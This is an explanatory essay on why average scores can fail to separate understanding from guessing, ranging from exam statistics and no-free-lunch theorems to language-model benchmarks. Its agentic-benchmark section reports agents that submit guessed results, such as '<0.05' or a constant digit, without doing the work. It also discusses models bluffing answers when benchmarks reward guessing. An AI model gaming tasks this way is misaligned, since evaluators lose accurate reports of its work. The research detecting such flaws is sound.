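# Can average performance scores tell understanding from guessing?

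## What an average score records and what it discards

An average score is a single number that summarizes how a person or machine did over many attempts at a task. Schools use averages to grade pupils, and AI developers use them to report how a model did on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with agreed answers. Averages make comparison easy by leaving out most of what happened during the test. A system that understands a task can therefore get the same average as one that guesses. Philosophers, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have all encountered this problem, usually under different names.

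### The terms

A *contingency* is one of the situations in which somebody scores a system, such as one question in a pub quiz, one position in a chess game, or one morning when a forecaster has to predict whether it will rain. The *weighting* is the share of the average that goes to each contingency. A teacher chooses it openly when the exam counts for 60% of a course grade and the homework for 40%. Often nobody chooses it. For example, a forecaster's record in a desert town consists mostly of dry mornings because most mornings there are dry.

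With n contingencies, write sᵢ for the score a system can expect in contingency i, and wᵢ for that contingency's weight. No weight is negative and together they add up to 1. The *average score*, or expected score, is then

A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ = Σ wᵢsᵢ

A pupil with 80 in the exam and 50 for homework gets 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68.

The *chance level* is the expected average score of a system that answers without using any information about the task, such as 50% for guessing coin flips. The *score profile* is the list of individual scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ before averaging. On a school report, the marks for each subject are a profile, and the grade average at the bottom doesn't show which subject got which mark.

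Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, use almost the same setup for question answering. They define a set of questions, a probability distribution over it, a set of possible answers, and a scoring function that gives each answer a mark between 0 and 1. The distribution serves as the weights. Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out that it need not treat all questions equally and can reflect how common, important or difficult each one is.

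### Eight junctions, three systems

Suppose a route through a town has eight junctions, each with a left turn and a right turn. Left is correct at junctions 1 to 4, right is correct at junctions 5 to 8, and each junction counts for one eighth of the score. One system, the coin-flipper, chooses at random every time. A second always chooses left. A third, the half-master, always chooses correctly at junctions 1, 2, 5 and 6 and incorrectly at junctions 3, 4, 7 and 8.

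| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 50% |
| Always "left" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Half-master | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The average records a system's total score but not which junctions it got right. Systems that never vary their answers can have 2⁸ = 256 different profiles on this route but only nine different averages, from 0/8 to 8/8, and 70 of those profiles average 50%. If a system may also answer at random, infinitely many profiles can share the same average, because a gain at one junction can offset a loss at another. Raising sᵢ by d/wᵢ and lowering sⱼ by d/wⱼ leaves A unchanged.

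An ordinary gap in knowledge can produce a half-master. The running example in Bieger and Thórisson's *Evaluating Understanding* is a full adder, a small circuit that adds three binary inputs, A, B and C. Suppose a system has worked out how A and B combine but doesn't know that C exists. Of the eight possible input combinations, it predicts the last binary digit of the sum correctly in the four where C is 0 and wrongly in the four where C is 1. It averages 50%, the same as the coin, although it would score 100% if it also accounted for C correctly. Bieger and Thórisson warn that when a test queries a whole phenomenon at once, a failure suggests that some understanding is lacking but doesn't show which part.

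The tie also depends on the weights. If 80% of the weight is spread evenly over the four junctions where left is correct, the system that always says "left" rises to 80% while the other two stay at 50%. If that 80% is instead spread evenly over the four junctions that the half-master knows, only the half-master's score rises. The coin-flipper gets 50% under every possible weighting. Only a system that scores 50% at every junction can do that, because putting all the weight on one junction gives the score at that junction. So the claim that a system "performs at chance" is incomplete without the weighting.

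A profile is better evidence than an average, but it has limits. An entry of ½ only shows up over repeated runs. On a single run, the coin-flipper produces a string of hits and misses that any system could have produced. A worse problem would arise if the half-master had mastered junctions 1 to 4 instead. It would say "left" at those four and, being exactly wrong at the rest, "left" there too, so its answers would all match those of the system that can only say "left". Telling these two apart would require changing the junctions.

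### Understanding, performance and competence

As a working definition for such comparisons, *understanding* means that a system's answers follow the structure of the task. They stay right when only the surface changes, and they change when the structure does. For example, a system that understands a set of junctions still turns correctly after the signposts are repainted, and it changes its turn when a street closure makes a different turn correct. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes one strand of the literature on understanding in similar terms, as success that survives structure-preserving variations and extends to relevantly new cases.

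Testers can build this idea into the scoring with *paired items*, two items that differ in one relevant detail and count as solved only if both answers are right. Suppose each of the eight junctions has a twin where roadworks have swapped the correct turn, and the half-master gets both items right at the junctions it has mastered and both wrong at the ones it reverses. All three systems still average 50% across the sixteen items. But the half-master solves four of the eight pairs, the coin-flipper can expect to solve two, and the system that always says "left" solves none. The pair score is also an average, but of pairs solved rather than single answers.

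The working sense draws on an older distinction between *performance*, the score that testers observe, and *competence*, the underlying ability that they want to measure. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, credits the linguist Noam Chomsky with introducing it. A native speaker of English who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because of limited working memory, despite knowing the grammar. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity. Yet when experimenters show them puppet shows, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Firestone interprets this as evidence that the infants knew about gravity all along but lacked the motor control to show it.

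Performance does not always reflect competence. Two creatures may perform alike for different reasons, which is a common complaint about accuracy benchmarks, or they may perform differently despite similar competence. Firestone is mainly concerned with the second case.

One driver crosses town with a map, while another follows a rule of thumb and turns towards the church tower at every chance. On ordinary days both arrive, so a tally of arrivals scores them equally and discards the difference in how they navigate. When the city closes a bridge, the driver with the map works out a detour and the other ends up at the water. Psychologists have used the same contrast to study animals. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes Edward Tolman's 1948 finding that rats which had learned a maze could take routes they had never walked, which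 they could not have done by memorising a sequence of turns.

Using a map can also lead to consistent failure. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines a walker who uses a map of Toronto with its compass rose aligned opposite to a real compass. The walker gets lost *robustly*, meaning that small changes in the conditions would not prevent it, but is still using a map. Yetman's claim concerns internal representations, and he leaves open whether having them amounts to understanding. The inverted map still describes the half-master fairly well at junctions 3, 4, 7 and 8, where its answers depend on the street layout but are reversed.

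Anyone can excuse a bad score by claiming a hidden competence. One can check that claim by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers tried teaching one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, which Firestone takes as a reason to think he lacked the competence itself.

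### The objection from lookup tables

A sceptic can reply that no behavioural test, paired or otherwise, settles whether a system understands, because a table of stored answers could pass any such test. The best-known version of this objection is in the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block was criticising the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

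Block's argument starts from the fact that a person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Some of these strings read as conversations in which one party always responds sensibly. Suppose a very large team writes all of those down, perhaps giving the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types out the next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. The machine responds sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the cleverness is the team's. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose brilliant games are therefore no evidence of his own ability.

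One reply is that such a machine could never exist. If a judge had only ten things to say at each turn, a conversation of a hundred turns would have 10¹⁰⁰ branches, far more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated the limit from how much information a region of space and time can hold and how fast signals can cross it. His summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), puts the longest test a memorising machine could pass at a few seconds.

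That is a good answer for anyone who wants to use an open-ended conversation as evidence. It is weaker against Block's conceptual claim, which requires only that the machine be possible in principle. It doesn't protect a fixed test, because a table with a thousand entries is enough to answer a thousand published questions. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence. If he is right, Block's example gives no reason to look inside the machine.

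The dispute can stay open for average scores, because the question there is only whether a system's answers draw on the structure of the task or come from guessing. A lookup table does not guess, so if it scores 100%, the score correctly rules guessing out. A table that holds only the test's own items then fails as soon as somebody rewords a question or swaps a correct turn. Block's complete table, with an entry for every rewording and every closed street, would pass those checks too, and would count as understanding in the working sense. People who side with Block will call that a defect, and they may well be right about the full philosophical notion of understanding.

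Evidence from inside a system can further narrow the explanations for a correct answer. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss a story in which somebody moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is away. A model that says Maxi will look in the blue cupboard may have tracked his belief, seen the story in its training data, or responded to some feature of the wording. Giving the cupboards transparent doors helps distinguish these explanations, since Maxi could then see that the chocolate is in the green one. The researchers think the strongest evidence comes from altering the model's internal record of Maxi's belief and checking whether its answer changes to match.

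### Two questions, and the ground between them

One question is whether a system that understands a task can score no better than chance. Another is whether a system can score well above chance without understanding the task. Evidence on one question often has little bearing on the other. The adder example suggests how knowledge can cancel out in a sum, at least when the knowledge is partial. Knowledge can also be hidden by a constraint on performance or by interference within the system. Queloz and Beckmann argue, for example, that a language model's disappointing output may conceal sound procedures that competing mechanisms have drowned out.

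A score well above chance has a different weakness. Given enough contingencies, it can rule out guessing, but it doesn't establish understanding. Systems that neither guess nor understand mostly rely on *shortcuts*, patterns that give right answers on the test items without being the structure the testers had in mind. Suppose the correct turn at seven of the eight junctions is the one with the red signpost. A system that follows red signposts scores 87.5%. It uses real information about the town, but none about where the streets go. Testers often guard against memorisation with a *held-out test set*, items that they keep out of training and use only for scoring. If they draw those items from the same town, with the same pattern of signposts, the red-signpost system will do about as well on them.

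Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor who wonders whether to trust an AI model's diagnosis of a puzzling case. The model's score of 95% on a diagnostic benchmark gives her some reason to trust it, but an untrustworthy model that relies heavily on shortcuts could get the same score as a trustworthy one.

Even a purely behavioural definition of understanding can require more than a good average score. Leyton-Brown and Shoham require both a passing grade, for instance 0.7, and a negligible probability, for instance below 0.001, of a "ridiculous" answer, one that scores 0. They also want natural rephrasings of each question to count as part of the subject. By their rule of thumb, 1,000 randomly drawn questions are often enough to estimate the average, while estimating the rate of ridiculous answers often takes 10,000. The limit on ridiculous answers matters most where answers can earn partial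 credit. On a test with only right and wrong answers, every mistake scores 0, so the limit becomes a requirement of at least 99.9% accuracy. A system that follows red signposts would still meet that requirement in any town where the signposts never mislead.

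## A multiple-choice exam in which guessing earns marks

Suppose a multiple-choice exam has 100 questions with four options each. A right answer earns one mark, and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. Somebody who picks options at random has a ¼ probability of getting each question right and can expect 25 marks, which is the exam's chance level.

Few blind guessers get exactly 25. The number of lucky hits, X, follows the binomial distribution:

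P(X = x) = C(100, x) × (¼)ˣ × (¾)¹⁰⁰⁻ˣ

Here C(100, x) is the number of ways to choose which x questions the guesser gets right. Each question adds ¼ × ¾ = 0.1875 to the variance of the total, so the variance is 18.75 and the standard deviation is √18.75, or 4.33 marks. About 70% of blind guessers score between 21 and 29.

To rule out blind guessing at the 5% level, we need the lowest score that fewer than 5% of blind guessers reach. Under the binomial distribution, 6.9% of them score 32 or more and 4.5% score 33 or more, so the threshold is 33. In *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020) also recommend the binomial distribution for hearing tests in which patients choose from a fixed list of answers over many trials, because one divided by the number of options is the right benchmark only for a single trial.

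A score of 33 doesn't rule out much else. A candidate who knows 11 answers and guesses the other 89 can expect about 33 marks. A candidate who knows only five can expect about 29 and will usually fall short of the threshold, despite knowing something.

### The best of many tries

The threshold of 33 applies to a single attempt. AI developers often try several models, or many wordings of a prompt, and report the best result. If F(x) is the probability that one blind guesser scores x or less, then t independent guessers all score x or less with probability F(x)ᵗ. The best of them scores above x with probability 1 − F(x)ᵗ, which grows quickly with t.

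| Blind guessers | Chance that the best one reaches 33 | Score needed to rule out guessing at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 33 |
| 10 | 37% | 38 |
| 100 | 99% | 41 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 44 |

The best of ten blind guessers scores 31.8 on average, almost seven marks above the usual chance level. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose using this expected best score as the baseline when reporting the best of several prompts. They tested six small language models on 16 multiple-choice tasks, trying up to 200 sets of worked examples in the prompt and keeping the best result. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 of 288 comparisons, but in 56 of those (22%) it did no better than the expected best of equally many random guessers. Five of the 16 tasks account for 51 of those 56 cases, so on most tasks the models did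 better than chance even by this stricter standard.

Longer tests make the problem smaller. With 100 two-option questions, ten tries raise the expected best score from 50% to 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, Yauney and Mimno calculate that raising it to 57.5% takes more than 10,000 tries. Their formula assumes that the tries are independent. But two wordings of a prompt may produce nearly the same answers, in which case 200 prompts amount to fewer than 200 independent tries and the stronger baseline is too strict.

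### Two candidates with the same 55 marks

Suppose candidate A knows 40 answers and guesses blindly at the other 60. A can expect 40 + 60 × ¼ = 55 marks. Candidate B knows only 10 answers, but on each of the other 90 questions B can eliminate two wrong options and guess between the remaining two. B can also expect 10 + 90 × ½ = 55 marks.

Both are far above every threshold in the table, so neither is guessing blindly throughout. But the total doesn't show whether a candidate knows 40 answers or 10. Their score profiles are very different. A's has 40 entries of 1 and 60 of ¼, while B's has 10 entries of 1 and 90 of ½.

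The classical correction for guessing on an exam gives a score of R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W is the number of wrong answers and k is the number of options per question. Suppose a candidate knows K of N answers and guesses blindly at the rest. On average, the guesses produce (N − K)/k right answers and k − 1 times as many wrong ones. Dividing W by k − 1 therefore gives, on average, the number of correct guesses, and subtracting that from R leaves K.

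The correction works for A, giving 55 − 45/3 = 40, the number of answers A knows. B also gets 40 but knows only 10 answers. The correction assumes that a candidate either knows the answer or has no idea, and B is somewhere in between on 90 questions. After the correction, each of those is worth ½ − ½ × ⅓ = ⅓ of a mark to B, for a total of 30. One could defend those marks as fair credit for partial knowledge, but then the corrected score no longer counts known answers. The assumption also fails for a candidate with a firm misconception, who loses ⅓ of a mark on a question where a blind guesser would break even.

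A simpler reason the correction can't separate A from B is that it only rescales the scores when nobody leaves a blank. In that case W is 100 − R, so the corrected score is (4R − 100)/3, and everyone stays in the same order. The order can change only when some people leave blanks. For example, a third candidate who knows 40 answers and leaves the other 60 blank gets 40 marks before the correction, 15 fewer than A, and 40 after it, the same as A.

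Another way to make guessing harder is to add more options to each question. MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, has ten per question. On a 100-question exam with ten options each, A would drop to 46 marks. B would keep 55 only by eliminating eight wrong options before each guess instead of two, which takes much more knowledge.

### The guessing parameter

Item response theory, a family of statistical models that many test developers use, estimates how easy each question is to guess. In its three-parameter model, a person with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

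P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. The guessing parameter, c, is the probability that even a very weak candidate gets the question right. Test developers estimate c from many people's answers instead of assuming that it is ¼. If two of the four options are silly, c may be close to ½. If one wrong option is tempting, c may be below ¼ because weak candidates fall for it.

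The guessing parameter changes how much a right answer counts as evidence. On a hard question with a = 1 and b = 2, a strong candidate (θ = 2) is 28 times as likely as a weak one (θ = −2) to answer correctly if nobody can guess the answer, but only 2.4 times as likely if c = ¼. A right answer to a hard question is therefore weak evidence of ability when it comes from somebody who keeps missing easy ones.

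This helps tell A from B because the model takes into account which questions each of them got right. If the 40 answers that A knows are the easiest 40, A's marks will be concentrated there, while B's will be spread more evenly over the exam. But c is a property of the question, so it is the same for A, who guesses blindly, and for B, who eliminates two options first. A good estimate of c also requires answers from many weak candidates.

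### Scores below chance

A candidate who scores 0 on the exam is almost certainly not guessing. A blind guesser would miss all 100 questions with probability (¾)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion, and would score 17 or less only 3.8% of the time. To avoid the right answer that reliably, a candidate needs some information about what it is. The half-master in the town with eight junctions likewise needed some information to turn the wrong way every time at four of them.

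Psychologists use the score expected from guessing to detect people who fake memory loss. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes one such test, the Test of Memory Malingering, which starts with 50 line drawings. The examiner then shows each drawing next to a new one and asks which of the two the person has seen before. Somebody with no memory of the drawings would get about 25 right by guessing. About 3.2% of people choosing at random would get 18 or fewer, so a score in that range suggests that the person recognises the drawings and is deliberately picking the others.

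Examiners have adapted the method for defendants who say they can't remember a crime. According to *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia*, they take details from police reports or witnesses and offer each one alongside a plausible false alternative. A defendant who guesses has a 0.6% chance of picking the true detail in four or fewer of 20 questions. But if the false alternatives sound likelier than the truth, an innocent person who wasn't there could also score below chance. Similarly, a pupil who believes that heavier objects always fall faster may score below chance on a physics exam. A score well below chance rules out guessing, but it doesn't by itself show that the person knows the right answers.

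The method also misses people who know how it works. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, note that a substantial proportion of fakers deliberately answer at random, which gives them the same expected score as somebody with a genuine impairment. One idea they examine is to check whether the order of the answers, which the total score leaves out, resembles a truly random sequence.

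In practice, the memory test uses a much higher cut-off, which *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* puts at 45 out of 50. A lower score on the later trials counts as a sign of faking, because recognising drawings is easy and even patients with real brain disorders do quite well. Someone guessing could easily score 30, but that score would be suspicious in a patient, so it is more useful here to compare scores with those of other patients than with chance.

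### When a blank is better than a guess

On an ordinary exam, a candidate who doesn't know an answer should still guess, because a blank earns nothing and a guess might earn something. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the same incentive helps explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", the model scores better on average by making up a date. Kalai and colleagues show that this holds whenever the model thinks some answer might be right.

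Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still put "I don't know" below a reasonable-sounding answer with made-up facts. Developers use scores like these to choose between models, so they conclude that adding a few special tests for made-up facts won't be enough. OpenAI, where several of them work, makes a more limited causal claim in a plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*. It says that evaluations encourage guessing but don't directly cause the falsehoods.

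The remedy they propose is to charge for wrong answers and to announce the price beforehand. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −L. Somebody whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from giving it. That is more than 0 when

p > L / (1 + L)

So a tester who wants candidates to answer only when p is above a threshold t should set the penalty at L = t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, although the 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2. The classical correction for guessing sets L = 1/(k − 1), which makes the threshold 1/k. On a four-option exam, a blind guess then earns nothing on average, but a candidate who can eliminate even one option should still answer.

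Higher penalties do separate A from B, provided both know how likely they are to be right and leave a question blank when a guess would lose points.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more confident than | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 55 | 55 |
| ⅓ | 25% | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 75% | 40 | 10 |

The difference comes from the questions left blank. If A and B ignore the instructions and answer every question at a penalty of 3, each has an expected score of 55 − 3 × 45 = −80, and they tie again.

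Several national exams have deducted marks for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues note that these exams state the penalty in their instructions, while most earlier tests of language models applied penalties without mentioning them. A model then has to guess how cautious to be. If the penalty is stated, the same model can answer when unsure if the penalty is small and hold back if it is large.

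Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work published in *Nature*. They gave 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and says nothing if its two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would have left it out. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, models did better with the safeguard at every penalty, including 0, where they picked the better of their two answers instead of staying silent.

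Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always prints "I don't know" would have beaten them. The experiment is good evidence that the scoring rule can decide which version of a model looks better. It doesn't show how much of the problem would disappear if developers trained and selected models under the new rule, which is the more ambitious part of the argument.

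The effect of penalties also depends on how well a model can judge its own answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a threshold of 0.85 makes a right answer worth 0.15 points and a wrong one −0.85, and warns that this incentive doesn't guarantee that the model can accurately estimate its chance of success. If B is confident in every coin-toss guess, B will answer every question and get a terrible score, even though B can eliminate half the options on most of them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) therefore recommends separately reporting whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

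Some evidence suggests that models have the necessary signal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an older model, GPT-4o, was less likely to decline a question when its measured confidence was higher, even without being given a threshold. Confidence predicted its behaviour about ten times as strongly as alternatives such as question difficulty. Teaching a model to adjust to different penalties is a further step. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that training with one fixed penalty gives a model one fixed threshold, and that an earlier project had to train a separate model for each penalty.

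### A benchmark that subtracts wrong answers

The widely watched benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) already penalizes mistakes. It cites Kalai and colleagues for the claim that current evaluations reward guessing, and its main score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. There is no penalty for refusing to answer. The scale runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives equally many right and wrong answers scores 0. This scoring corresponds to a penalty of 1, so answering raises a model's expected score when its confidence is above 50%.

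When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind it, reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0. Soon afterwards Gemini 3 Pro took first place, although The Decoder reported that it had a hallucination rate of 88%. By the benchmark's definition, this means that of the questions Gemini 3 Pro didn't get right, it answered 88% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the rest.

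Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the original ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, but Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

The published figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% right and a net score of 46, answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% declined or partly answered. Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers but also far more wrong ones, so Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes it once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches a little over half a point.

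A model could get a hallucination rate of 0% by refusing every question, so the rate can't replace the net score. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score.

### Agents that can guess

Some benchmarks, such as agentic ones, have no list of options, which makes it harder to say what a guesser would score. Agentic benchmarks give an AI system tools and a many-step task, such as repairing a program, and usually check only the result. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for such tasks that a system could pass by guessing.

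Human reviewers and two language models rated transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a system did, on a scale from 0 to 3. A transcript gets 0 if guessing has practically no chance of success, for instance because the task requires working code. It gets 2 if there are so few possible answers that guessing could produce a meaningful pass rate, and 3 if the system clearly reasoned its way to a guess and the guess was good enough. The language models were included in the hope that they could eventually check far more transcripts than people have time to read.

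The clearest problems were in CORE-Bench, where a system must rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report details of the results. A task may take hours of computing, but the final question may be about the colour of a line or the label on an axis, which has few plausible answers. Some systems reported a p-value as "<0.05", a common result in scientific papers, without finishing the analysis. In an example from the scoring guide, a system that couldn't read a plot guessed Colombia after finding that the data covered only two countries.

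Guessing helps much less on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for systems that work through a command line. Mohl and colleagues found one guessable task, in which the required program prints a single digit from 0 to 9. One system wrote a program that always printed the same digit, which had a 10% chance of passing, but it failed. Even if the system always used that trick, one such task among 85 would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to its expected average.

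Automatic checking with GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 93% of the guessing problems that human reviewers confirmed, while checking with Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 44%. These estimates come from 79 transcripts that people checked, and the reviewers sometimes disagreed about what counted as a problem. A transcript was also more likely to be flagged if the system in it had tried to guess, so a guessable task could go unnoticed when every system did the work honestly.

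A flagged transcript shows that guessing is possible on a task, but not how many points it would earn across the benchmark. That number was easy to calculate for the 100-question exam. For an agentic benchmark, someone would have to measure it, for example by instructing a system to skip the work and submit its best guess. Mohl and colleagues suggest a similar approach, which is to build agents that deliberately try to cheat so that weak tasks are easier to find.

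## Averaging over every possible pattern: the no-free-lunch theorems

Average scores on an exam depend on which questions the tester chooses. A tester could avoid this choice by averaging over every possible pattern, giving each the same weight. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that every learning method then ties with random guessing. His results and several related ones are called *no-free-lunch theorems*, because a learner's good scores on some patterns are offset by bad scores on others.

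### Wolpert's theorem

The theorem is about *supervised learning*, in which a system sees examples with the right answers and then predicts the answers for new cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not. A learner is told whether six kinds are tasty and has to predict the other two.

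Those two kinds could turn out in four ways. Both could be tasty, neither could be, or only one could be, which can happen in two ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two, and neither right in the last. If all four cases count equally, the learner averages 50%, the same as guessing by coin flip.

A *target function* is a complete list of the right answers, such as one verdict for each kind of bowl. Wolpert (2021) restates the general result in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*. If every target function has the same weight, every learner has the same expected accuracy on cases it hasn't seen, which is 50% when there are two possible answers. Every learner also has the same distribution of errors, so none is more likely than another to do very well or very badly.

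Wolpert leaves out the seen cases to separate generalising from memorising. If they counted, a lookup table that stored the six known answers and guessed the other two would get seven of the eight right on average, or 87.5%, whatever the target function is.

### Eight sequences of three bits

A smaller example shows why the tie happens. Suppose a predictor has to guess three bits in order and is shown each bit after guessing it. One predictor, the repeater, guesses 0 first, then guesses that each later bit will match the one before it. A second always guesses the opposite of what the repeater would, and a third guesses by tossing a coin.

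On the sequence 011, the repeater guesses 0, 0, 1 and gets two hits, missing only the second digit.

| Sequence | Repeater | Opposite | Coin (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 001 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 101 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 111 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

A cleverer predictor would do no better. Whatever bits a predictor has seen so far, half of the sequences that start with those bits continue with 0 and half with 1. Any guess is right half the time, so three guesses give 1.5 hits on average.

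Every deterministic predictor, meaning one that always makes the same guess after the same bits, has the same spread of scores as well as the same average. The repeater gets no hits on one sequence, one hit on three, two hits on three and three hits on one, and so does the opposite rule. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz gives a short proof in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019). For any predictor, exactly one sequence produces a given order of hits and misses, because you can build it bit by bit, writing down the predicted bit for a hit and the other bit for a miss. For the repeater, hit, miss, hit gives 011. The number of sequences with k hits out of n is therefore the number of ways to place k hits among n guesses, C(n, k), just as for tosses of a fair coin.

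A deterministic predictor needs seven guesses, one before it has seen anything and one each after 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. That makes 2⁷ = 128 predictors, all with the same average and the same distribution of scores. But no two have the same profile, because a predictor's guesses can be worked out from its scores. Its scores on the four sequences that start with 0 add up to 8 if its first guess is 0 and to 4 if its first guess is 1, and the later guesses can be worked out in the same way.

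The coin's actual scores on randomly chosen sequences also follow the 1, 3, 3, 1 pattern. To tell the repeater from the coin, a tester would have to notice that the repeater always gets three hits on 000 and none on 101.

The tie also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose predictors can give probabilities, and one always says 50%. If a forecast loses points equal to its distance from the true bit, this hedger gets 0.5 per bit and ties with everyone else at 1.5, although its score never varies. If the forecast loses the square of that distance, the hedger gets 0.75 per bit, or 2.25 in total, while every predictor that commits to 0 or 1 still averages 1.5. The hedger then averages more than the coin, though it has learned nothing about the sequence.

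### Changing the weights

Now suppose the tester gives 000 and 111 a weight of 1/4 each and the other six sequences 1/12 each. The repeater averages (3 + 2)/4 + (2 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1)/12 = 1.83 hits. The coin stays at 1.5, and the opposite rule drops to 1.17.

These weights follow from a simple rule, which is to give equal weight to each possible number of 1s. A three-bit sequence can contain zero, one, two or three 1s, so each total gets a quarter of the weight. 000 and 111 get a quarter each, while the three sequences with one 1 share a quarter, as do the three with two. A tester who weights the totals equally could claim to be as neutral as one who weights the sequences equally, but the repeater comes out ahead only when the totals are weighted equally.

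The two weightings differ in whether earlier bits help predict later ones. Suppose the first two bits were 00. If all sequences are equally likely, the next bit is still 0 with probability ½, so learners do no better than guessers. Under the second tester's weights, 000 is three times as likely as 001, so the probability is ¾. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao, Gordon and Spears, who described the equal weighting of all target functions as a random universe in which learning is impossible.

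But a tester could just as well give the extra weight to 010 and 101. The repeater would then average 1.17 and its opposite 1.83. The average separates the two rules only if the tester assumes some patterns are more likely than others. In this game, all 128 predictors tie only when all eight sequences have equal weight. If one continuation of the same past had more weight than the other, a predictor could score higher by guessing the heavier one.

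Wolpert doesn't think that non-uniform weights solve the problem. He points out that saying real patterns aren't all equally likely gives no reason to use one learner rather than another unless we also say which patterns are likelier. He also has a version of the theorem that averages over all possible weightings. If one learner does better than another under some weightings, it does correspondingly worse under the rest.

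Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that averaging over all weightings brings back the uniform weighting. The three-bit game supports this, because averaging a predictor's score over many weightings gives the same result as using the average weight of each sequence. If the collection of weightings doesn't favour any sequence, that average weight is one eighth for every sequence, which is the uniform weighting.

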